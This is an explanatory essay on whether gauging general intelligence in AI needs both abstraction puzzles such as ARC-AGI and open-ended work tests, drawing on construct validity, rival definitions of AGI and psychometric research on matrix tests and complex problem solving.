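# Whether measuring general intelligence in AI requires both abstraction tasks and open-ended reasoning tests

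## Two kinds of test and the claim that both are needed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for a computer system with the breadth of ability that people have. Researchers measure how close a system has come with tests called benchmarks, and much of the debate concerns two kinds. Abstraction tests consist of small puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of an unstated rule and has to produce the one output that fits it. The best known are the grids and games of ARC-AGI, a series that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize now runs. Open-ended tests consist of tasks that a competent person could do well in many ways, such as producing an analysis, a design or a research report, so somebody has to judge the result.

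In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, the best models score at or near the maximum on all three generations of ARC-AGI. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did hand-graded real work to the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### One puzzle and one piece of work

The puzzle below is a simplified version of ARC task c97c0139, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces as a typical case of geometric reasoning. A dot is an empty cell, R is red and C is cyan.

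```
Example 1
. . . . .        . . . . .
. . . . .        . . C . .
. R R R .   →    . R R R .
. . . . .        . . C . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

Example 2
. . . . . . .        . . . C . . .
. . . . . . .        . . C C C . .
. R R R R R .   →    . R R R R R .
. . . . . . .        . . C C C . .
. . . . . . .        . . . C . . .

Test
. . . . .
. . R . .
. . R . .
. . R . .   →    ?
. . R . .
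. . R . .
. . . . .
```

Nobody tells the solver what to do. In both examples the red line stays and cyan cells appear around it, so the solver has to work out where the cyan goes. Example 1 fits many rules, among them "put one cyan cell on each side of the middle". Example 2 rules that one out, because there a line of five gains a layer of three cells on each side and then a layer of one. Each layer is two cells shorter than the one before, and the result is a diamond with the red line across its middle. That still leaves two rules standing. Under one, the layers go above and below the red cells; under the other, they go on both sides of the line, whichever way it runs. The examples cannot separate them, since both lines are horizontal. The test line is vertical. The above-and-below rule would leave it bare, while the rule that treats the line as an axis gives the expected answer:

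```
. . . . .
. . R . .
. C R C .
C C R C C
. C R C .
. . R . .
. . . . .
```

All the difficulty is in finding the rule, since drawing the answer afterwards takes no special knowledge and little effort. Real tasks are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and usually three to five examples. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong. ARC-AGI-3, the newest generation, replaces the grids with small turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting.

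One example of open-ended work comes from *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work by Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether, for tax purposes, she should close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual US rule, a seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. For these two dates, the five-year periods begin in October 2021 and January 2022, so if Anna lived there from then until she moved out, she has well over two years of residence in either case. An AI agent correctly concluded that both dates qualified, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a sale delayed past then could cost her the whole exclusion.

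The agent answered Anna's question correctly but left out the deadline, which she had not asked about. An answer key can't settle whether the work was good, because a short letter and a long memo might both serve her well, and a grader has to decide how heavily the missing deadline counts against either. The agent has to find the facts in the client's records, apply a public rule, and decide what she needs to know beyond what she asked. Research tasks are similar but larger. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) built a benchmark of 40 whole data science projects and graded what AI models produced against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for an open-ended answer.

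Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge, from crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already acquired. ARC's designers want to test only fluid intelligence. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the puzzles draw on ideas that people have at birth or learn very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. They avoid even written English, which ARC Prize regards as a cultural artifact. Open-ended tests do not correspond closely to crystallized intelligence. A multiple-choice exam on the tax code would draw on acquired knowledge, but it would have an answer key and so would not be open-ended. Anna's case also requires knowledge of a tax rule, but the agent knew the rule and applied it. It missed a consequence of the rule for her plans.

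### Length and constraint

The two sample tasks differ in how tightly they constrain the answer. People often confuse this with how long the work takes, but the two are separate. Problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, take professional mathematicians hours, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), yet each has a single right answer that a grader can look up. Shorter tasks can allow many answers. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) contains 820 problems, 528 of them with a rubric, and people in the pilot had about 15 minutes for each. One problem presents a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code in the letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. A good response questions the letter, because ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963.

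The Remote Labor Index consists of long, open-ended tasks, all real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI, a data company that helped make the index, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional.

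| | One right answer | Many acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 grids | GIM's rubric-graded problems |
| Hours or days | FrontierMath | Remote Labor Index |

The usual comparison, a grid puzzle against a professional project, is between diagonally opposite cells of this table, so both features change at once, as do the knowledge and tools required. When a model does well on ARC-AGI and badly on the Remote Labor Index, nobody can tell from those two scores whether the trouble lay in the latitude the work allows, its length, or something else, such as using design software. To separate these causes, a researcher also needs results from the other two cells.

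Some tests are hard to classify as one kind or the other. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recorded a run of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, that lasted 19 days without human help, but the benchmark's headline result is a solve rate. Many different programs may do a job, but a check can often settle whether a given one does. ARC-AGI-3 also allows many routes, but its goals do not vary, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both mechanics and goals as "closed-ended", so it belongs with the abstraction tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses "open-ended" more broadly, applying it to ARC because the solver has to construct a grid instead of picking one from a list. In the narrower sense that matters for the dispute over AGI, a task is open-ended only if it allows many acceptable answers or routes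 and a grader has to judge or check the result.

### What a score is evidence of

Most people who test AI systems on coloured grids hope to learn something beyond how well the systems handle grids. Psychologists have worked for seventy years on when such an inference from a test score is sound. They call the ability behind a score the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as an attribute that testers suppose people have and assume shows in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argued that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. The same ARC score may therefore be good evidence that a system can infer visual rules but poor evidence that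 it is generally intelligent.

Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024, whose scores should converge to some degree if all three measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different abilities. If mathematics scores agreed as closely with spelling scores as with each other, they would probably reflect something broader than mathematical ability. Predictive evidence is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who has applicants manipulate blocks. The employer has no interest in blocks, but the score may predict something that matters on the job.

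Agreement between tests can mislead when the tests share a format. In simplified form, a score is a sum:

*score = λθ + m + e*

Here θ is the system's level on the construct, λ is how strongly the score responds to it, m is the method effect (the part of the score that comes from the test's format or set-up) and e is chance error. Two grid tests share much of m as well as θ, so a high correlation between them is weaker evidence that they measure θ than it looks. Agreement between a grid test and a written report would be stronger evidence because their methods have less in common. Method effects can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness, the software that decides what a model sees and remembers during a test.

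Messick described two faults that a test can have. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test covers too little of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when the score also reflects something else, which can make it too low or too high. For example, poor readers can score too low on a test of subject knowledge because they struggle to read the questions, and a musician who has already practiced the piece can score too high on a sight-reading exam.

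Critics have said ARC has both faults. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, thought the grids might only assess image recognition, since earlier language models could accurately solve similar problems described in text. An open-ended test such as a freelance project covers more of what people do, but a model may fail it because of a file format. Messick warned in particular about "authentic" simulations of real tasks, because their rich context supplies clues that may have nothing to do with the construct.

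Benchmark makers have been slow to adopt these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against an answer, 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The published benchmarks that the AGI debate inherited therefore fall mostly in the left-hand column of the table.

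### Three meanings of "needed"

The statement that a score for general intelligence needs both kinds of test can mean three things, which do not stand or fall together.

The claim that both kinds of test are needed may be a claim about definition. If general intelligence includes both inferring new rules and completing loosely specified work, then a score that leaves either out underrepresents the construct, regardless of how the two abilities correlate. The choice of construct also determines what counts as a contaminant. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader ability that American mathematics teachers adopted in their standards. Similarly, tax knowledge contaminates a measure of fluid intelligence but arguably belongs in a measure of general competence.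 No experiment on models can decide which of those two measures should be called a measure of general intelligence.

On a statistical reading, the claim means that each test provides information about systems that the other does not. Cronbach and Meehl would let one test replace another only if the two correlate so closely that there is "negligible reliable variance in either test, independent of the other". In other words, apart from chance error, one score must determine the other. The statistical claim can be false even if the definition of general intelligence includes both abilities. If every model that was good at puzzles were equally good at projects, one test would be enough to rank them all, and the other would be redundant. Whether both tests are needed can also change over time. When a test saturates, with the best systems all scoring close to the maximum, it no longer separates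 those systems, and another test is needed to do so.

The practical claim is that anyone who wants to forecast what a system can do needs both scores. This presupposes the statistical claim, since a test that adds no information cannot improve a forecast. Extra information is not enough, because it may reflect a quirk of the test's format that has no bearing on performance outside the test. A useful predictor also does not have to measure the construct cleanly. Messick notes that if a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, a test's reading demands are relevant to predicting performance in that job, even though they make the test a worse measure of knowledge.

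Whether both kinds of test are needed in practice also depends on what one wants to predict. Cronbach and Meehl mention an older distinction between tests as "signs" and tests as "samples". A grid puzzle is at most a sign of ability at other tasks, while a freelance project is a sample of work a client might buy. A firm deciding whether to hand over its bookkeeping to an AI system would want a sample of that work and might have no use for grid puzzles. Someone asking how a system will handle kinds of work that do not exist yet cannot sample that work and may have only signs to rely on.

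### The rival claims

One rival view is that a single kind of test is enough. ARC Prize argues strongly for abstraction tests, calling ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". It reasons that skill at a particular task depends heavily on prior knowledge and training data, and that developers can buy both. A high score on real work may therefore reflect how thoroughly a company prepared its model and be weak evidence of how well the model learns. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* adds that ARC Prize's games are the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, the same demands that real tasks make of agents.

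The point about bought skill is a strong objection to any test whose tasks resemble the training data. The common-denominator argument is weaker because it implies that ARC scores should predict performance on real work, and Patel and colleagues object that nobody has shown that strong ARC performance predicts practical utility. Even ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI after the model's near-perfect result in September 2026, and it acknowledged that ARC-AGI-3 does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

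The opposite view is open to people who define AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, a definition that ARC Prize rejects. They can treat success at real work as sufficient and the puzzles as having little practical importance. Patel and colleagues instead use problems that are difficult because they combine several kinds of reasoning over widely available knowledge. If it worked well enough, a single test of this type might require both abstraction and open-ended reasoning.

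Other researchers doubt that any single score makes sense. Recht told Science News that it does not matter whether models are generally intelligent, since attempts to measure general ability do not necessarily clarify what the models are good for. Hernández-Orallo complained that many developers publish one accuracy figure per benchmark without showing which types of question the model got right. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought that the benchmark results companies report allow reasonable comparisons between models but reveal little about real-world capabilities. These remarks date from early 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since, but the objections are mostly about measurement and do not depend on the models being weak. If the sceptics are right, the definitional claim does not apply, because there is no single construct for a score to cover.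 The statistical and practical claims still apply to a list of separate results, since one result can duplicate another and the whole list can fail to predict what a system will do.

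## What definitions of general intelligence ask of a test

Whether measuring general intelligence requires both abstraction tasks and open-ended reasoning tests depends on how general intelligence is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition. Some define it as efficient learning, some as success across all possible environments, some as a list of human abilities, and some as the capacity to do paid work. These definitions require quite different tests.

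### Efficiency at acquiring skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the history of computer chess. In the 1970s, many researchers believed that a strong chess program would need planning, learning and most of the rest of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the program and the lessons from building it applied only to similar board games. A machine can play chess without the general abilities that people use for it. Chollet distinguishes two ways developers can give a system skill: building in knowledge of the task (priors) and adding training data (experience). ARC Prize's objection about skill gained in these ways goes back to this argument. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players well below champion level found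 reliable ways to beat it.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skills. In simplified notation:

*I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]*

The average runs over a scope, a set of tasks the tester has to choose. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching that level. The sum runs over the courses of training that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start. E stands for experience, the amount of new and relevant information it receives in training. GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution still missing after the starting system is combined with the shortest program that does perfectly in training.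 Chollet measures all three in program length. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the starting system takes only another 800 bits, P is 0.2.

In an invented example, two systems always learn a task to the same standard, and ω · θ is 1. System A has P = 0.2, E = 0.2 and GD = 0.6, so its score is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The developers of system B built in most of the solution, so it has P = 0.7, E = 0.1 and GD = 0.2, and its score is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A scores six times as high, although both do the task equally well. Built-in knowledge lowers B's score because it raises the denominator and also shrinks the part of the task that is new to B. By the same reasoning, an agent that already knew the tax code thoroughly would score almost zero on Anna's case, however well it advised her.

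Nobody can compute this formula exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, and Chollet thinks it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He instead chooses tasks that control the terms that are hard to measure. Tasks that need only what people know from early childhood let test-takers start from similar priors. Providing about three examples per task, with no way to generate more, keeps experience small. Using tasks the developers have never seen keeps generalization difficulty high. Accuracy can then stand in for efficiency. Chollet designed the ARC grid tasks to meet these requirements.

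But the formula also allows tasks without grids or a single right answer, because the scoring function only has to return a number, and a rubric can do that. A tester could invent a country with its own tax code, give the agent the statute and three decided cases, and grade its advice to a client. The agent would still draw on ordinary reading and professional habits, but it could not have studied the law. Chollet similarly proposes training a system on one game, then measuring how much experience it needs to learn variants that its developers have never seen. The faults he lists in ARC include an "overly close-ended and binary" format and a lack of established validity. He says an ideal benchmark would show how well it predicts success on a range of real-world tasks, which requires evidence from outside the puzzles.

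The weakest premise is that people use "intelligence" to mean efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and offers his only as a useful one for research.

### Success in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They make the range as wide as they can, including every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward it can pay out is limited:

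*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)*

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor: an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, so a measure of intelligence should reward that preference. Deep Blue excels in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all others, so it would score very low, below even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

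The definition doesn't specify a finite test, since the sum has infinitely many terms, and nobody can compute K exactly. A tester could run the agent in randomly generated programs and weight the results by program length, but this would cover only a sample of the environments. Legg and Hutter regard this as normal and compare it with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal and accept that every test approximates it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still described building a practical test from the definition as "not straightforward".

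A sample drawn by these weights would consist largely of tiny games. In one that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down". Describing a client, her records and the law that applies to her would take a very long program, so professional work would get almost no weight. The support this seems to give abstraction tests depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a language with a built-in tax code, Anna's case would be short. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change how agents rank, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent ones if the language is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the definition gives no reason to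 weight simple environments more heavily than complicated ones, and it no longer appears to favor puzzles.

Chollet objects to the universal scope of Legg and Hutter's definition. People are very good at planning short routes through a set of points but do badly when asked for the longest route, which suggests to him that human intelligence is specialized too. He would measure AI only on tasks that matter to people. The two definitions also treat prior knowledge differently. An agent that learns quickly scores higher under Legg and Hutter's formula because it starts collecting rewards sooner, but knowledge it had from the start does not lower its score.

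### Lists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. It takes these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. ARC-AGI falls under on-the-spot reasoning, which also includes planning and understanding what other people know, so a perfect score would demonstrate only part of one of the ten abilities.

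The list includes some open-ended items, such as writing a paragraph on the benefits of exercise or naming as many uses for a pencil as possible, but these take minutes. It leaves out long professional projects because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI. They also distrust complicated tasks as evidence of ability, because a system can use a strength to hide a gap. A model that can read an entire codebase at once may seem to remember it, although it would retain nothing the next day. Separate memory tests expose this gap. The objection is fair, but complicated tasks can still provide evidence of intelligence. People also make up for poor memories with notebooks, and we still learn something about their intelligence from their work.

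Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) has eight basic faculties, such as attention, learning and reasoning, and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Problem solving includes fluid reasoning, which ARC was meant to test, and "knowledge discovery", the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. Burnell and colleagues would give the same secret tasks, in varied formats, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report a profile across all ten faculties. They recommend separate tests of real workflows for any system that someone plans to deploy. They call the two approaches "complementary", with the cognitive tests helping to explain why a system fails and the workflow tests helping people decide whether to use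 it. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to performance on practical tasks.

Both frameworks take their divisions from human psychology, which may not suit machines. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for AI, and that AI will develop abilities outside their list. A list also doesn't specify how to combine its entries. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that Hendrycks's version is a flat checklist, on which a system with no long-term memory can still score nine points out of a hundred for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) interprets the same psychological theory as requiring adequacy in every domain. On that reading, a serious gap in memory or hearing could disqualify a system even if it passed both an abstraction test and an open-ended test.

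*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to another ambiguity in Hendrycks's definition, which does not specify whether a system only has to perform well when prompted. If that isn't enough, evaluators have to observe what the system does unprompted, which fixed questions cannot show.

### Economically valuable work

Work-based definitions are as old as the term itself. Burnell and colleagues trace "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, whose definition required systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. In the crudest modern version, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. Definitions based on the range of tasks a system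 can do are more plausible. They require it to do most paid work as well as people do or, in the extreme case that Hendrycks and colleagues call "Replacement AI", to do almost all work, including physical tasks, better and more cheaply.

A test based on this definition would sample real jobs, grade the work by the standards of the people who pay for it, and include cost in the result. Puzzles matter only if they predict performance on those jobs. The Remote Labor Index is close to such a test, but freelance projects are a small part of the economy. A full version would have to sample every occupation and include a way to weight an hour of surgery against an hour of translation. Wages are the obvious weights, but they might fall for any work that machines took over, and then the weights would change because of the progress the test was supposed to measure.

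These definitions also do not require the system to have learned how to do the work. A collection of narrow programs, one for each occupation, would meet them. Chollet would say that the intelligence belonged to the engineers who wrote the programs, because they could write one for a new occupation and the programs could not.

### How much a puzzle covers

If general intelligence is defined by a list of abilities or by the work a system can do, it includes knowledge, memory and communication. ARC deliberately leaves most of these out, so its puzzles alone test too little of general intelligence.

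Human intelligence tests are a counterexample to the argument's assumption that a test must contain whatever it measures. People who do well on abstract matrix puzzles also tend to do well at other mental tasks, so a narrow test can indicate a broad ability. In 2019, Chollet used this fact to support his hope that a program that solved ARC at a human level could do a wide range of other human tasks. But he had rejected the same inference for chess, because a task may require general abilities from people but not from machines. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hopes researchers once had for chess. Whether puzzles alone can indicate general intelligence in machines is therefore an empirical question that the definitions can't answer.

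Chollet answers the coverage argument by saying that tax cases and coding projects only reintroduce skill that developers can give a system through training data or built-in knowledge. One premise of this reply is that such skill is not part of general intelligence. That is true by his definition but false on Hendrycks's list, which includes general knowledge among its ten abilities. An employer also has no reason to care how a system acquired the skill.

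The other premise is that developers cannot get a high score on puzzles through extra training data or spending. Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that they did. ARC's published description was detailed enough for developers to guess what the secret puzzles would be like and to generate practice material in bulk. The team that won the 2024 competition scored 53.5% by training a language model on synthetic puzzles and then on variants of each test item. The 2025 winners scored 24% on a harder version, using a modified form of the same system with more and better synthetic data. Hackett adds that the 2025 system was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner by Chollet's own definition, since it needed more data. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024, at a cost of $456,000 for 100 puzzles. This evidence is indirect, because the methods and prices do not show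 how much of each solution the system already contained. It does show that a system can have had a great deal of practice at puzzles that require very little knowledge, and in that respect puzzles differ from professional work only in degree.

### Judgement, problem-finding and invention

The opposite argument is that only open-ended work shows the most important parts of intelligence. In a grid puzzle, somebody has already decided that there is a problem, that it has a solution and what form the solution takes. In research and professional work, those decisions are often the hard part. Anna's agent answered the question it was asked and failed to see that another one mattered more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* that his benchmark for AGI was always whether a system could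 invent its own hypotheses, and that this was "clearly missing". He also counted reasoning among the missing abilities at the time, so the interview states the criterion clearly but is poor evidence about current models.

Open-ended work does not always involve finding a problem, however. A freelance brief usually says what the client wants and leaves only the execution open. Tests with an answer key can also measure some kinds of problem-finding. The GIM problem about a letter from 1955 with a ZIP code requires the solver to notice a flaw that the question never mentions, and a grader can check for that against a fixed answer. ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to work out the goal. But an answer key cannot give credit for a good question that the test writer had not thought of. The claim that only open-ended tests are adequate holds for that case, which is much narrower than "real work".

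Invention is also hard to judge when it occurs. Burnell and colleagues note that people commonly expect creative work to be both new and good, but that quality is subjective, especially when the work has no precedent. They would instead test related processes, such as producing many distinct ideas. Novelty is no easier to judge, because a research proposal may look original to a grader who hasn't read the papers it recombines, so the score again reflects training data. Open problems in mathematics avoid much of this difficulty, since nobody has published a solution and a proof is either correct or not. A system that proves an open conjecture has shown invention, although somebody else found the problem.

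### The case against measuring intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters (stability), and that success comes from a real underlying trait (realism). They keep only generality, which they define as average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, and argue that it does not depend on stability or realism. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for handball and badminton and fails at polo. The second looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that fits all three games. The third optimizes for all three and succeeds.

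The story shows that one can pursue breadth without believing in a general trait. It doesn't show that no such trait exists, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the search for one fails. Chollet uses sport to make nearly the opposite point, arguing that people's results in running, swimming and basketball would correlate, and that "physical fitness" is a useful concept even though it is not any one thing in the body. Dhar and colleagues also report that models' results on ARC-AGI follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, which reflects human preferences between models. This is evidence against using ARC-AGI to predict what users like, but users may prefer an answer for its style.

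An average score doesn't show how success falls as tasks get harder, so Dhar and colleagues add a measure of this. They plot success rate against difficulty and call a model more general the less its successes spread along the difficulty scale. On its own, this measure can rate a weaker model as more general than a stronger one. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, their formula makes the first about 32 times as general. Evaluators would therefore need to report how far up the scale a model succeeds as well as how sharply its success rate drops.

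Even without the word "intelligence", someone has to decide which tasks count in Q, just as Chollet has to choose a scope, Hendrycks a set of weights and an economist a set of wages. If Q reflects what people now use AI for, it will contain few coloured-grid puzzles and a lot of open-ended work. If it also includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet, evaluators cannot sample them directly, so puzzles built to be unfamiliar may again be worth including.

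One of Hackett's two reasons for rejecting benchmarks as measures of intelligence is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. The history of ARC fits the law well. But while the law explains why a particular score loses its meaning, it doesn't imply that there was nothing to measure, and evaluators can respond by writing new tests and keeping them secret.

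The other objection goes further and applies to open-ended tests as much as to puzzles. Hackett argues that general intelligence cannot just be the ability to solve well-defined problems as they arise, because a large enough library of separate programs could do that. People interpret each problem in light of wider goals, whereas a language model has no goals of its own and does nothing until someone prompts it. Long agent runs, such as the 19-day programming run that Epoch AI recorded, weaken the claim about prompting, though a person still set the goal. The objection also assumes that a generally intelligent system must choose its own goals. Legg and Hutter assume only that it pursues a goal, which their environments supply through rewards. An evaluator who agreed with Hackett would have to give a system no task and judge what it chose to do, and evaluators who disagreed about what is worth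 doing would score the same choice differently.

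## What human testing shows about puzzles and open-ended problems

Psychologists have long asked whether people who solve abstract puzzles well also do well at less tidy problems, as AI researchers now ask about models. In 1904 Charles Spearman compared students' results in different subjects and found that every pair correlated positively. In his figures, reproduced in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020), Classics correlated 0.83 with French, on a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one. Even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated 0.45.

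Hundreds of later studies found the same pattern. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of this shared variation. It usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the total variation in a diverse set of tests, according to *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016). Some tests reflect *g* more closely than others.

### Matrix puzzles

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John C. Raven developed in 1936, is the best-known human test that resembles ARC. The solver sees a three-by-three array of figures with the bottom right one missing and chooses the figure that completes it. In an example from Hambrick and colleagues, each row has one of each large shape, and the small triangles gain a column with each step to the right and a row with each step down. The missing figure needs three rows and three columns of triangles, and only one of the options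 has them. As in ARC, the solver has to work out the rule, but picks the answer from a list instead of constructing it.

Tests like Raven's are among the best indicators of fluid intelligence, which is very close to the general factor. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the two were either statistically identical or correlated between 0.93 and 0.99. Most of the studies were too small to detect a difference, but the largest also found no difference.

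Those correlations are between factors, so they don't show that Raven's measures general intelligence almost perfectly. Researchers extract a factor from several tests so that each test's peculiarities largely cancel out, but a single test like Raven's keeps its own. Gignac (2015), in *Raven's Is Not a Pure Measure of General Intelligence*, estimated how large they are. In three large samples, Raven's shared about half its variance with the general factor, a correlation of about 0.7, and another tenth with other tests of fluid reasoning. About a quarter was specific to Raven's, reflecting consistent differences between people that were unrelated to how they did on the other tests.

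A correlation of 0.7 is high for a test that uses only one kind of item. Still, a difference of a few points between two people on Raven's may only show that one of them has a knack for matrices. Adding a different kind of test would improve a measure of human general intelligence more than adding more matrices, which would measure the same knack again.

### Problems that change as people work on them

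The psychologists who began research on "complex problem solving" thought that intelligence tests were too simple and static to predict how people handle real problems, so they built computer simulations. In Tailorshop, the player runs a clothing manufacturer for twelve simulated months, deciding on hiring, prices and advertising. MicroDYN, a more recent test, uses tasks that take about five minutes. The player might vary a handball team's training methods, work out which ones affect how hard the players throw, and use that knowledge to reach a set target. MicroDYN has hidden rules and a fixed goal, so it is closer to ARC-AGI-3 than to a client's tax problem. Tailorshop is closer to professional work because knowledge of business helps and a player can run the company in many ways.

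*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem solving. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) breaks this average down into 0.58 for small artificial systems like MicroDYN and 0.34 for realistic simulations like Tailorshop. Intelligence tests therefore predicted performance best on the simulations that were most like puzzles.

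This looks like evidence that realistic problems require something that intelligence tests miss, and some of the early researchers proposed a separate ability. Süß and Kretzschmar disagree, pointing out that the realistic simulations gave less reliable scores, often from a single run, and that players brought different amounts of knowledge to them. When 137 Berlin high school students played Tailorshop twice, reasoning was the only part of a broad intelligence test that helped predict their results. Reasoning affected those results mostly through what the students knew about the system.

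Prior knowledge also affects how much intelligence matters. Weise (2024), in *Shedding Light on the Still Fuzzy Relationship*, followed students through five simulations as they learned to vary one thing at a time. Intelligence correlated most strongly with performance when students had a medium amount of this strategic knowledge, and less strongly when they had little or a lot. A correlation between puzzles and practical problems thus partly depends on how experienced the people in the sample are.

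Kretzschmar and colleagues' study of 227 German university students, which Hambrick and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing whether both kinds of test are needed. Adding interactive problems improved predictions of the students' grades when the only other test was of reasoning with figures, but not when the predictions already used a general factor from a varied set of intelligence tests. This suggests that the interactive problems made up for the narrowness of the figure puzzles, and that other conventional tests could have done the same. But grades are a limited criterion because they come mostly from coursework and exams. A test of open-ended problem solving might add more to a forecast of how well someone runs a company.

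### How unreliable scores hide a relationship

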